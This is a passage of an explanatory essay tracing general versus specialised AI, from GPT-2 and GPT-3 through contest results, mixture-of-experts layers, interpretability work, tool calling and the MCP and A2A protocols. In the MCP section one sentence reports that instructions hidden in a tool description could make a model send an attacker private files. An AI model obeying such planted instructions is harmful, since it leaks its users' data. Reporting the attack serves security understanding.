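The total is 3.10. If training raises the probability of "120" to 0.6, the total falls to 1.31. The same total therefore falls when the model gets better at translating, subtracting or recalling a fact, although nobody has labelled these as different tasks for the model. A model could memorise this one difference. But there are about half a million pairs of different whole numbers below 1,000, so a method of subtraction would reduce the total while storing far less information than memorising every answer, though training doesn't guarantee that the model will find such a method.

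OpenAI's GPT-2 was an early test of how many tasks one trained model could do. Since 2018, the best language systems had learned first from general text and then from labelled examples of one task, so each task still needed a separate system. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) called the systems of the day "narrow experts" and suspected that training on one task, with data from one field, was a major reason why they coped badly with anything unfamiliar. Researchers had tried combining tasks by hand, but the two most ambitious attempts covered only 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and objective. Radford and colleagues thought hundreds or thousands might be necessary.

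"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" (2019) describes training GPT-2 on ordinary web pages, which were expected to contain examples of tasks such as translation. In one example, someone complains about the word "perfume" and says the French "parfum" is somewhat better, which gives the translation of a single word. The training data was about eight million pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had rated well.

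A system for one task has to learn p(output | input). A general system has to learn

p(output | input, task)

because the same article might need a summary or a translation. With a language model, the task can simply be more text. "Translate into French" is a sequence of tokens like any other, so the user's request does the job that a broker or a directory did in a network of programs. GPT-2 answered questions about a passage at least as well as three out of four earlier systems, without the 127,000 training examples those systems had used.

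### A shared representation

The florist's programs needed an agreement about what "snow: 3" meant because each stored information about snow in its own way, and in the 1990s people had to negotiate such definitions one term at a time. A language model converts every token into a vector and passes it through the same weights, whatever the task. Mistakes in predicting the text of weather forecasts and road reports both change those weights, so training favours a representation of snow that works for both.

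Developers also avoided the incentive problem that had held back KQML and the Semantic Web, which were useful only after many people had done extra work for machines. The training text already existed because people had written it for one another, for their own reasons.

This approach has drawbacks. Anyone can look up "snow-depth" in an ontology and object to the definition, but a network with billions of weights has no such entry. Training also doesn't settle conflicts the way a designer might want, because when web pages disagree, the model gives more probability to whatever usually follows in similar text, which may be false.

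Skills are also only partly shared between tasks. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, translated Romanian into English almost as well as the best specialised system, scoring 39.5 against 39.9 on a measure of overlap with human translations. From English into Romanian, it scored 21.0 against 38.5. Its training text was 93 per cent English by word count, and a model can learn enough Romanian to read it without learning to write it well.

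### GPT-3 and the term "foundation model"

Those scores come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues did not train it further for any test. They put examples in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, followed by a new case for it to complete. They called this in-context learning, and it does not change the weights.

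| Test | Best specialised system | GPT-3 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Questions that people had typed into Google (Natural Questions) | 44.5 | 29.9 |
| Questions in a conversation about a passage (CoQA) | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic on a passage (DROP) | 89.1 | 36.5 |
| Eight language tasks combined (SuperGLUE) | 89.0 | 71.8 |
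| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 76.1 | 49.4 |

GPT-3 lost five of these six comparisons, and on the last it did no better than a coin toss. Newell's trade-off between power and generality still seemed to hold in 2020. But each specialised score came from a system that its developers had adapted to that test, whereas one GPT-3 took all of them. On CoQA, GPT-2 had been more than 35 points behind the leader only a year earlier. (Most of the "specialised" systems had themselves learned from general text before their developers tuned them, so the comparison is between two uses of the same technique.)

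The driver stuck behind the farmers' tractors could have typed his question into GPT-3 and got an answer, because a language model accepts any text. The answer might have been bad, but no programmer would have had to foresee the blockade.

Whether this counts as adapting is less clear. Brown and colleagues left open how much the examples in a prompt teach the model a new task and how much they help it recognise one from its training. They tested GPT-3 on a few tasks unlikely to be in its training text, such as using an invented word in a sentence after reading the word's definition, and it did well.

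Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, named such systems "foundation models", meaning models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The Stanford group considered "general-purpose model" but thought the term hid the fact that such a model is unfinished until someone adapts it.

Bommasani and colleagues used "emergence" for behaviour that a model acquires in training without anyone explicitly building it in. Their main example was in-context learning, which OpenAI had neither specifically trained for nor anticipated. This is much closer to the predicted emergence than anything in the history of communicating programs, but it happened inside one network, during training that people had designed and paid for. Bommasani and colleagues also warned about "homogenization". When everyone adapts the same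 few models, a flaw in one of them spreads to everything built on it, whereas programs written by many separate teams would have had different flaws.

### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) had already offered a general explanation for results like these. Researchers who build their own understanding of a subject into a program improve it quickly, but the gains level off. As computing gets cheaper, a method that can use much more of it eventually does better. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods of this kind. His examples were chess, where deep search beat Kasparov in 1997; Go, about twenty years later; speech recognition; and computer vision.

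Sutton's speech recognition example is right about the decades after DARPA's 1970s competition, but less accurate about the competition itself. He said that statistical methods, which did much more computation, beat systems full of human knowledge. But Harpy, which beat Hearsay-II in 1976, used a third as much computing, and people had written its grammar and pronunciations by hand.

Language models fit the lesson rather awkwardly too. Sutton wanted systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Language models learn by a general method that improves with more computing, but they learn mostly from a record of what people have discovered.

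A general method doesn't necessarily produce a general system. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned from human games and then by playing against itself, and it beat top players. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, points out that at first it could play only one of the game's three sides, and only on maps it had trained on. A human beginner has no trouble with a new map. Sublime used this and other cases to argue that deep neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. AlphaStar seems to support the smaller conclusion that a network trained on narrow data stays narrow. It is weaker evidence about networks trained on broad data.

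### Tuned and general models in programming contests

Sutton's argument concerns the long run, so a specialised system could still outperform a general one at a given time. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, allows some fairly close comparisons between the two. Contestants have ten hours over two days to solve six problems. They can make up to 50 submissions per problem and earn partial credit, and the maximum total score is 600.

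OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a specialised system, o1-ioi, that competed in 2024. It began as o1, a general model that OpenAI had trained to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI gave it further training on programming, and people designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. The model writes 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, along with random test inputs.
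2. The procedure groups together the programs that produce the same outputs on those inputs.
3. It ranks the groups, using a learned score and penalties for failed tests.
4. It submits a program from the best group, starting with the hardest part of the problem.

The system scored 213, about the middle of the field. Without its selection procedure, 50 programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI later ran o3, a newer general model, on the same problems without that procedure. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. They scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. For example, it would write a slow but simple program and compare its outputs with those of the fast one.

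The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialising, because o3 also had more training. OpenAI's ratings on CodeForces, a contest website, separate the two effects a little better. All the specialised work on top of the general o1 raised its rating from 1673 to 2214, a gain of 541 points. An early version of o3, the next general model, reached 2724, which was another 510 points higher.

In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) found a similar pattern two contests later. They collected 22,000 contest problems and trained two Nvidia models on worked solutions that another company's general model had generated. The table shows the average share of points that models earned on the 2025 problems with one attempt.

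| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (30 billion weights) | 21.7% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion weights) | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.2 (a general model they didn't tune) | 66.0% | – |

After tuning, the small model outperformed an untuned one 18 times its size. Tuning helped the large model much less, and GLM-5.2 beat both. The team then used GLM-5.2 to generate the worked solutions instead, which raised Ultra's score to 59.4 per cent, still below GLM-5.2's.

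Ficek and colleagues ran a version of Ultra privately during the 2026 contest, under the same time and submission limits as the contestants. It scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant and a gold threshold of 361.12. The IOI didn't supervise the run. Because the system used up to 760 Nvidia processors at once, they describe the comparison as having equal time limits but not equal resources.

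Tuning probably accounts for only a small part of that score. The system worked in five rounds, each time submitting ten varied solutions per problem and using the marks to write better ones. On the 2025 problems, tuning had raised Ultra's score from about 273 points to 304, and the five rounds raised it to 502. It's hard to tell whether the contest training was necessary without running GLM-5.2 through the same rounds. The year before, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had reached gold level with OpenAI's general gpt-oss-120b by generating, grouping and ranking many solutions. The most useful specialised part of these systems seems to be the procedure for getting solutions from the model.

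### The mathematical olympiad, 2024–2026

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have nine hours to write proofs for six problems. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised systems on the problems, which people first translated into formal language. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together the systems solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal result, but they took two to three days.

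A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, with language models that read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limits. Google had given its model some extra olympiad material, so some specialisation remained. Neither model was on sale, and *MathArena* (2025) reports that the publicly available models it tested all scored below 40 per cent on the same problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medals were a smaller advance than this gap suggests, because available models had already shown most of the necessary ability on earlier problems.

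In July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, announced that their AI models had achieved perfect scores at the maths Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned any human help. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, calls Xiaohongshu's model the first to get a perfect score.

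An investor then reported that four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, had scored 42 in his own test. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents built on Claude had marked the investor's entries, while the IMO's graders had marked the two Chinese ones. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about AI grading. It describes a version of Nvidia's Nemotron that its developers trained for olympiad mathematics. The official graders gave it 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. They gave its proofs for Problems 3 and 6 only one point each, though two separate AI evaluations had credited both proofs. If AI graders tend to miss the same gaps, adding more of them won't help much.

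*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter unofficial test of five general models. A proof got seven points if it was complete and none if any essential step was missing. A different AI model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems both in Anthropic's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, a program that manages a model's attempts at a task.

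These results suggest that training for the olympiad helps a weaker model reach gold, and that the strongest general models can now reach it without such training. The one advantage formal proof keeps is that its correctness doesn't depend on a grader's judgment.

### Where specialised programs still lead

Biologists who want the shape of a protein in 2026 still run AlphaFold or a similar program. AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had determined by experiment, and it predicts the position of each atom. Papers often describe what a protein does but seldom give its coordinates, so a model that learns mainly from text has little chance to learn to predict them. AlphaFold is specialised in its data and output more than in its underlying technique. Bommasani and colleagues had already listed protein sequences among the kinds of data that researchers were modelling with the same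 type of network as text.

Chess players likewise still use chess engines. Stockfish began as a program that searched ahead through possible moves, and its developers later added a neural network to score positions. It can examine millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer. A language model playing unaided must choose its moves by generating text, which is a slow way to search and takes a lot of computation.

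A general model that can run other programs has little need to match AlphaFold or Stockfish, since it can use them. Specialised systems are also likely to last wherever someone needs the same kind of answer millions of times and the cost of each answer matters. Forecasting snow on mountain roads may well be such a case.

### Breadth and reliability in late 2026

Mathematics and programming contests suit AI unusually well because a computer can check many of the answers, which lets developers generate almost unlimited practice material. The International Linguistics Olympiad is a better test of breadth. Its contestants get a few sentences in a language they have probably never encountered and have to figure out how it works.

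*The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) reports how five AI systems did on the 2026 problems, as marked by the contest's own jurors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 would have come fourth among the human contestants, and Google's Gemini 3.6 reached silver level. The other three did worse than half the contestants, and the two that entered through an open competition would have been in the bottom 5 per cent. An automatic scoring method ranked the systems in the same order as the jurors but gave the weakest three 12 to 14 points more.

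The best general models can compete with the strongest school students in at least two different fields, one of which involves material new to the models. Two years earlier, no general model had done this in mathematics. But current models vary widely, and a model's results can depend heavily on the software that runs it, called a harness. On the 2026 mathematics problems, the same GLM-5.2 model averaged 20.7 points in its own company's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points. The harness couldn't make up for every weakness, and the weaker models failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs.

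A high score after many attempts doesn't mean that a system is reliable on the first. Nvidia's tuned Ultra earned about half the points on the 2025 programming problems with one attempt and more than four-fifths after five rounds of feedback. In five further runs on the 2026 problems, its totals ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the same system could finish just behind the best human contestant or well ahead. The florist gets no such feedback before the van sets out, so she finds out that the route was wrong only when the van gets stuck.

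### New ways to draw the line

A model that can do olympiad mathematics and linguistics isn't narrow, but many people would hesitate to call it an AGI. Since 2023 there have been several attempts to replace the division between narrow and general AI.

The levels of AGI that Morris and colleagues proposed at Google DeepMind let people report progress without declaring whether AGI has arrived. But Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", and few people in 2007 would have accepted such a system as what Goertzel and Pennachin meant by AGI.

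Hendrycks and colleagues instead measured how far models were from a fixed target. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent on their scale, less than half of GPT-5's score. GPT-5 cannot store new long-term memories, which matches one of Sublime's objections, that an AGI should remember earlier problems and not repeat its mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can disguise such a gap through what they call a "capability contortion", for example by feeding a model a very long record of past conversations each time. An assistant that relies on such a record can be useful for a week but become unmanageable after a year.

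Lawmakers needed a definition to determine which developers would have legal duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Bommasani and colleagues had rejected almost the same name. The Act's definition doesn't mention human performance or the ability to learn new tasks, so it describes broad AI rather than AGI.

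"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission added a rough test in 2025. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The Commission's guidelines describe a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that falls outside the definition because it can only transcribe speech.

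## Specialised parts inside and around general models, 2017–2026

Many general-purpose models contain hundreds of sub-networks that developers call experts, and most can also use separate programs for jobs such as arithmetic or web searches. Both can look like the predicted network of specialists, but the separate programs resemble it much more closely than the experts do.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

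A language model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers. In an ordinary model, every layer includes one large block of weights that all tokens go through. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google replaced that block with many smaller ones, called experts, and used only a few of them for each token. A small network called the router picks the experts. The design revived an idea from the early 1990s called a mixture of experts.

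Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the output of such a layer as

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that output, which is zero for any expert the router didn't pick. Suppose a layer has four experts, the router picks the two with the highest scores, and each vector has two numbers.

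| Expert | Router's score | Weight gᵢ | Output Eᵢ(x) | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.73 | (4, −1) | (2.92, −0.73) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | not computed | – |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.27 | (1, 3) | (0.27, 0.81) |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | not computed | – |

The two highest scores give expert 1 a weight of e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and expert 3 the remaining 0.27. Adding the last column gives y = (3.19, 0.08), which goes to the next layer. The design skips experts 2 and 4 for this token so that the model can store a lot while doing relatively little computation. OLMoE, an open research model, has about 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion of them for each token.

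OLMoE has 16 layers, each with 64 sub-networks called experts, and a router in each layer picks eight of them for each token. A single token therefore goes through 128 of the model's 1,024 experts, and the next token in the same sentence may go through a different 128. No single expert handles a whole question, even though the word "expert" suggests that one sub-network handles chemistry and another handles law.

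### What the experts specialise in

Herbst and colleagues studied what individual experts do by collecting the passages in which each one had the largest effect on the model's internal vector. A language model used these passages to write a one-sentence description of each expert's role. Given this description, a model could usually tell new passages that activated the expert from passages that activated other experts. This was true for every layer they tested in three models.

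One OLMoE expert responded mostly to patents and legal documents. Others had more unusual specialities, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), continuing the names of chemicals, or completing the rules of fantasy role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts specialise in small tasks rather than whole subjects.

They checked this with sentences written to match the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the matching expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. In 80 per cent of cases, the router didn't pick that expert for sentences written for other experts. This test is better evidence than another of their measures, which sorted the vocabulary into groups and scored how far each expert's output departed from the layer's average. Those scores were highest with 5,000 groups, but using smaller groups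 tends to raise this kind of score for any expert whose output differs from the average.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They sorted the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a widely used test, into nine fields and recorded how three models' routers weighted the experts. In the layers they describe in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts ranked near the top in almost every field and received up to 70 per cent of the total weight. *MoE Lens* (2026) likewise found that predictions depended mainly on a few experts and that the rest contributed very little.

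When Wang and colleagues suppressed the committee in a single layer of one model, the share of correct answers fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, depending on the layer. More than a third of the time the model gave no answer. The drop is large, but they didn't systematically compare it with the effect of suppressing other experts, so it doesn't establish that the committee matters more than they do. They also read the router's weights at the last token of each question by default. Multiple-choice questions often end the same way whatever their subject, so some of the overlap between fields may come from the format.

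*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this suspicion by examining individual neurons inside the experts. For each of several kinds of text, including medicine, mathematics and code, it identified the 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. Format also mattered, since the overlap between multiple-choice questions and longer written answers in the same category averaged only 35 per cent.

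The neurons for a given field were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other fields. This largely reconciles the two sides, because models do specialise by subject, but the subjects aren't divided neatly between experts.

Other studies suggest the same. *RouterInterp* (2026) took the 20 internal features that best predicted when a router would pick a given expert, and found that they covered many unrelated topics. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), 56 per cent of the experts in one model had a measurable preference for Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in another. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues against expecting a router's categories to match human ones unless developers train it to produce them.

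### Why the experts aren't narrow programs

Developers normally train all the experts and the router together, on the same data and towards the same goal. If the second number in the example should have been larger, a single training step might raise the weight of expert 3 and change the outputs of both chosen experts. The later layers adjust to those outputs at the same time.

An expert's output is therefore useful only to the rest of its own model, which makes an expert more like a logic gate than an expert system. The florist's weather program could forecast snow before anyone connected it to the other two, but Expert 3 couldn't answer a question by itself, because it takes in a vector that only the earlier layers produce and returns one that only the later layers can use. In terms of the coverage claim, the set Sᵢ of tasks that each expert can do alone is empty, although the whole model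 can do many.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes an exception that comes closer to the old forecast. Different organisations can train experts separately, each on its own data, and combine them in one model afterwards. To make this possible, each organisation must train its expert alongside a fixed copy of the same public model, so that every expert learns to work with that model. Lenat and Feigenbaum had argued that expert systems could cooperate only on top of a broad shared base, and FlexOlmo seems to support their argument, although its base is a trained network and not a million handwritten facts.

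### A shared workspace inside the model

A model whose knowledge is spread across so many parts needs a way to combine intermediate results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, presents evidence that Claude models do this partly through a small set of shared representations.

The title refers to a theory of the human mind in which many specialised processes work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in the 1980s and took part of the idea from blackboard systems such as Hearsay-II.

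Gurnee and colleagues first worked out how a small change in the model's internal vector would affect its chance of producing each token in the vocabulary, either immediately or later on. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts gave them a direction in the vector space for each token. They could then see which words were most active at each layer, or replace one active word with another and let the model continue.

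One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" was active in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated the test on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed as predicted in 70 per cent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

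A blackboard is useful because many programs can read the same entry. To test whether the model shares information this way, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Of 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 succeeded, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly, so the claim is well supported for some concepts and doubtful for others.

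Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on this workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" internally. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another experiment, they suppressed the most active words throughout a range of layers. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge whether a review was favourable and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

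The experiments support the idea of a blackboard inside the model, but not of specialists gathered around it. About 25 words were typically active on the blackboard at once, and they accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown that the rest consists of separate modules with their own functions. Their method finds only concepts that have a single-token name.

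Most of the tests were on the company's own models. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, provided some outside scrutiny before publication (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). They had several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers in late May and early June 2026, and the report changed partly in response. Their criticism is useful, but it isn't an independent replication.

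### Societies of thought

Minsky's idea of a society of mind has returned in work on reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that this working resembles a conversation between people with different personalities and knowledge, and that the resemblance helps explain why the working improves the answers.

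They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and four conventional ones, then used another language model to count conversational moves in the models' reasoning. After they adjusted for length, DeepSeek-R1 was 34 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model with the same base, to pose a question and then answer it. It was also 21 points more likely to switch points of view.

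These counts show only a correlation, so the researchers also intervened. They found an internal feature that was active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it in a smaller model derived from R1. The model's accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent.

Finally, they trained a model with 3 billion weights on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Questions and disagreements became more common in its reasoning, although they were not directly rewarded. A version that had first learned from written dialogues improved faster than one that had learned from monologues about the same problems, reaching 38 per cent accuracy after 40 steps compared with 28 per cent. But the version that had learned from neither eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

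The steering experiment is the best evidence that the conversational style has an effect. Steering also made the model check its results and set subgoals more often. In the researchers' statistical analysis, habits like these account for a little over a fifth of the gain, and the rest is a "direct" effect that the analysis doesn't break down further.

The evidence for separate voices is weaker. Kim and colleagues tested their judging model on transcripts of debates between two and eight people, and it counted the speakers fairly accurately. But that test gives little indication of how often it would find several voices in an argument written by one person. Even if the voices are distinct in style, the same weights produce all of them, and each can draw on everything the model has learned. A reasoning model is therefore closer to one person arguing both sides of a question than to Minsky's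 agents, which were different from one another and individually mindless.

### Calling a program outside the model

The programs around a model are separate, and many are as narrow as any from the 1980s. A model can use them through tool calling. Suppose the florist asks a model for the cheapest day next week to send a van across the mountains while avoiding snow.

1. The developer has already put a description of each tool into the model's prompt. One says that "get_snow_depth" takes a place and a date and returns the forecast depth of snow on the road at 6 a.m.
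2. The model works out from the question and the descriptions that it needs the snow forecast first.
3. It writes a request in a fixed format, with the pass as the place and Monday as the date. Ordinary software recognises the format and runs the weather program.
4. The software adds the result to the text in front of the model, which continues from there. It may request forecasts for the other days, then routes, then prices.

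The model itself only produces text. Developers train it on examples of successful calls, so it learns both when a call is likely to help and how to write one.

This is close to Nilsson's 1995 proposal for a general program that used specialised ones as tools. At the blockade, the model could advise the driver and use the route program to find out how far he would have to go if he turned back.

In 2022, the Israeli company AI21 Labs proposed an early design of this kind called MRKL (pronounced "miracle"). A router sent each question to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a currency converter, a database or a language model. A calculator can't read English, so the company's researchers trained a language model to extract the numbers and the operation from questions worded in different ways. People had previously written this sort of translator by hand.

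HuggingGPT, a 2023 system from researchers at Zhejiang University and Microsoft, used ChatGPT to coordinate models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. ChatGPT split a request into tasks and chose a model for each from its written description. Other software ran the models, and ChatGPT combined their results. For example, a user could supply a photograph of a boy and ask for a picture of a girl reading in the same pose, with a spoken description. Separate models would detect the pose, draw the picture, describe it and turn the description into speech.

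That is a clear case of composition, and ChatGPT needed no extra training to use each new model. But it had to plan the whole sequence correctly, and the repeated calls were slow. Its prompt also had room for only a few model descriptions, so the system narrowed the candidates by type of task and then by number of downloads. Within about two years, single commercial models could interpret pictures, draw and speak, which covered much of what this chain did.

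Finding the right tool is still a problem when there are many. In November 2025 Anthropic gave the example of five connected services with 58 tools between them, whose descriptions used about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. It introduced a tool for Claude that searches the other tools' descriptions and loads only the relevant ones. In Anthropic's own tests, this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49 to 74 per cent. The newer Opus 4.5 gained less, from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent, so a stronger model seems to need the search tool less, though it still benefits.

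### The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Without a common protocol, developers have to write a separate connector for each pair of application and tool. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that each application and each tool would need only one connector, much as KIF was meant to reduce the number of translators needed. OpenAI and Google announced support for MCP in spring 2025.

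The owner of a tool runs a server that lists the available tools and their descriptions. An application connects to the server, passes the descriptions to its model, and sends back any calls the model writes. A request for the snow depth on the pass might look like this:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_snow_depth",
    "arguments": {
      "place": "pass summit",
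      "date": "2026-11-10"
    }
  }
}
```

The florist's route program could have sent much the same request in KQML, the message language of the 1990s.

| Part of the exchange | KQML | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request | "ask-one" | "tools/call" |
| Label for matching the reply | "question-7" | 7 |
| Recipient | Named in the message | The server at the other end of the connection |
| Question | A logical statement with one value missing | The name of a tool, with a place and a date |
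| Meaning of the terms | A formal ontology, "mountain-roads" | A description in ordinary language |

The last row shows the most important difference. With KQML, the developers of both programs had to adopt the same ontology before a message was useful. MCP specifies the form of a request and the types of value it can contain, but like KQML, it doesn't define what "snow depth" means. It doesn't need to, because a general model reads the description. One weather service might label its figures "snow depth (in)" and another might use the German "Schneehöhe in cm". A model can usually match these as the same measurement in inches and centimetres, without anyone linking both labels to a common concept.

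This also makes the incentive problem much easier. A KQML translator was useless until another team had written one too, but the owner of the first MCP server could use it immediately with an existing model. The owner could also often base the descriptions on documentation already written for programmers.

The drawback is that the model's interpretation is a guess. If a description doesn't give the units, the model may assume centimetres, and its answer will look the same whether or not that was right. Reading ordinary language also creates a security risk. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a tool's description and make a model send the attacker private files. An old expert system would not have followed such instructions, because it could not interpret them.

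Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that one agent could hand a longer job to another without knowing how the other works inside. Each agent publishes a card with its address and a description of its skills. The receiving agent can open a task and report whether it is working, needs more information, or has finished. The florist's model might pass a delivery to a haulage company's agent, which could then request the load's height.

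A2A therefore does some of what KQML's "advertise" message and Smith's Contract Net did, although it has no built-in bidding. It records the state of a task but doesn't define what the haulage company owes the florist if the flowers arrive dead. Researchers on agent communication had concluded by 2013 that such commitments were a better basis for messages than private beliefs, but companies still have to settle them by contract or custom. Neither protocol has a general rule for choosing between two conflicting weather forecasts, so the model has to decide or ask a person.

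### The case for many small models

When a general model divides up a job, many of the parts are simple, such as copying an address from an email into a form. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025) argues against the usual practice of sending all such requests to one large general model, and outlines a procedure for moving applications to small ones. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends small models as the default, with large ones kept for the hardest cases, including complex reasoning, judgements that affect safety, and very long documents.

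A rough calculation explains the appeal. Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per request, a large one costs 20, and the small one can handle 80 per cent of requests. If every request goes to the small model first and the rest go on to the large one, the average cost is

1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5

which is a quarter of the cost of using the large model for everything. A small model can also respond faster, and its owner may be able to run it on the company's own computers.

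But the calculation assumes that something reliably detects the other 20 per cent. McCarthy complained that MYCIN didn't recognise cases beyond its abilities, and a small language model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. If a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently of the others, a model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will finish 82 per cent of jobs correctly, while one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish only 60 per cent.

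In Nvidia's programming-contest results, tuning enabled a small model to beat a much larger untuned one, but the general model GLM-5.2 beat both. This suggests that tuning is a poor substitute for general ability on hard problems. It doesn't rule out small models for routine work, since most office tasks are easier than contest problems.

Mixture-of-experts models also weaken the argument about cost. Qwen3-30B-A3B stores about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it needs roughly as much computation as a small model but can draw on more knowledge. It still has to keep all its weights in memory, but developers may be able to reduce memory use too. Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the expert neurons from six models, choosing which to keep with several fields in mind, and the models retained on average 91 to 98 per cent of their original performance. Removing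 half the expert neurons cut memory use by 36 to 43 per cent.

The case for small models is therefore strongest when a company has a steady stream of similar requests and an easy way to check the answers. Even then, the small model is usually a general language model trained further for the job. A small model that reads flower orders can probably handle a misspelled town or a note in French without a rule written for either.

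## Teams of AI agents and the return of the prediction, 2023–2026

From 2023, developers built many systems in which several language models worked on one job by exchanging messages. ChatDev, for example, gave copies of a language model roles in an imaginary software company, such as programmer and tester, and had them write a program by discussing it. By late 2025 some researchers thought that general intelligence might first appear in a team of AI agents, which was the old prediction except that most of the agents were no longer narrow.

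### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

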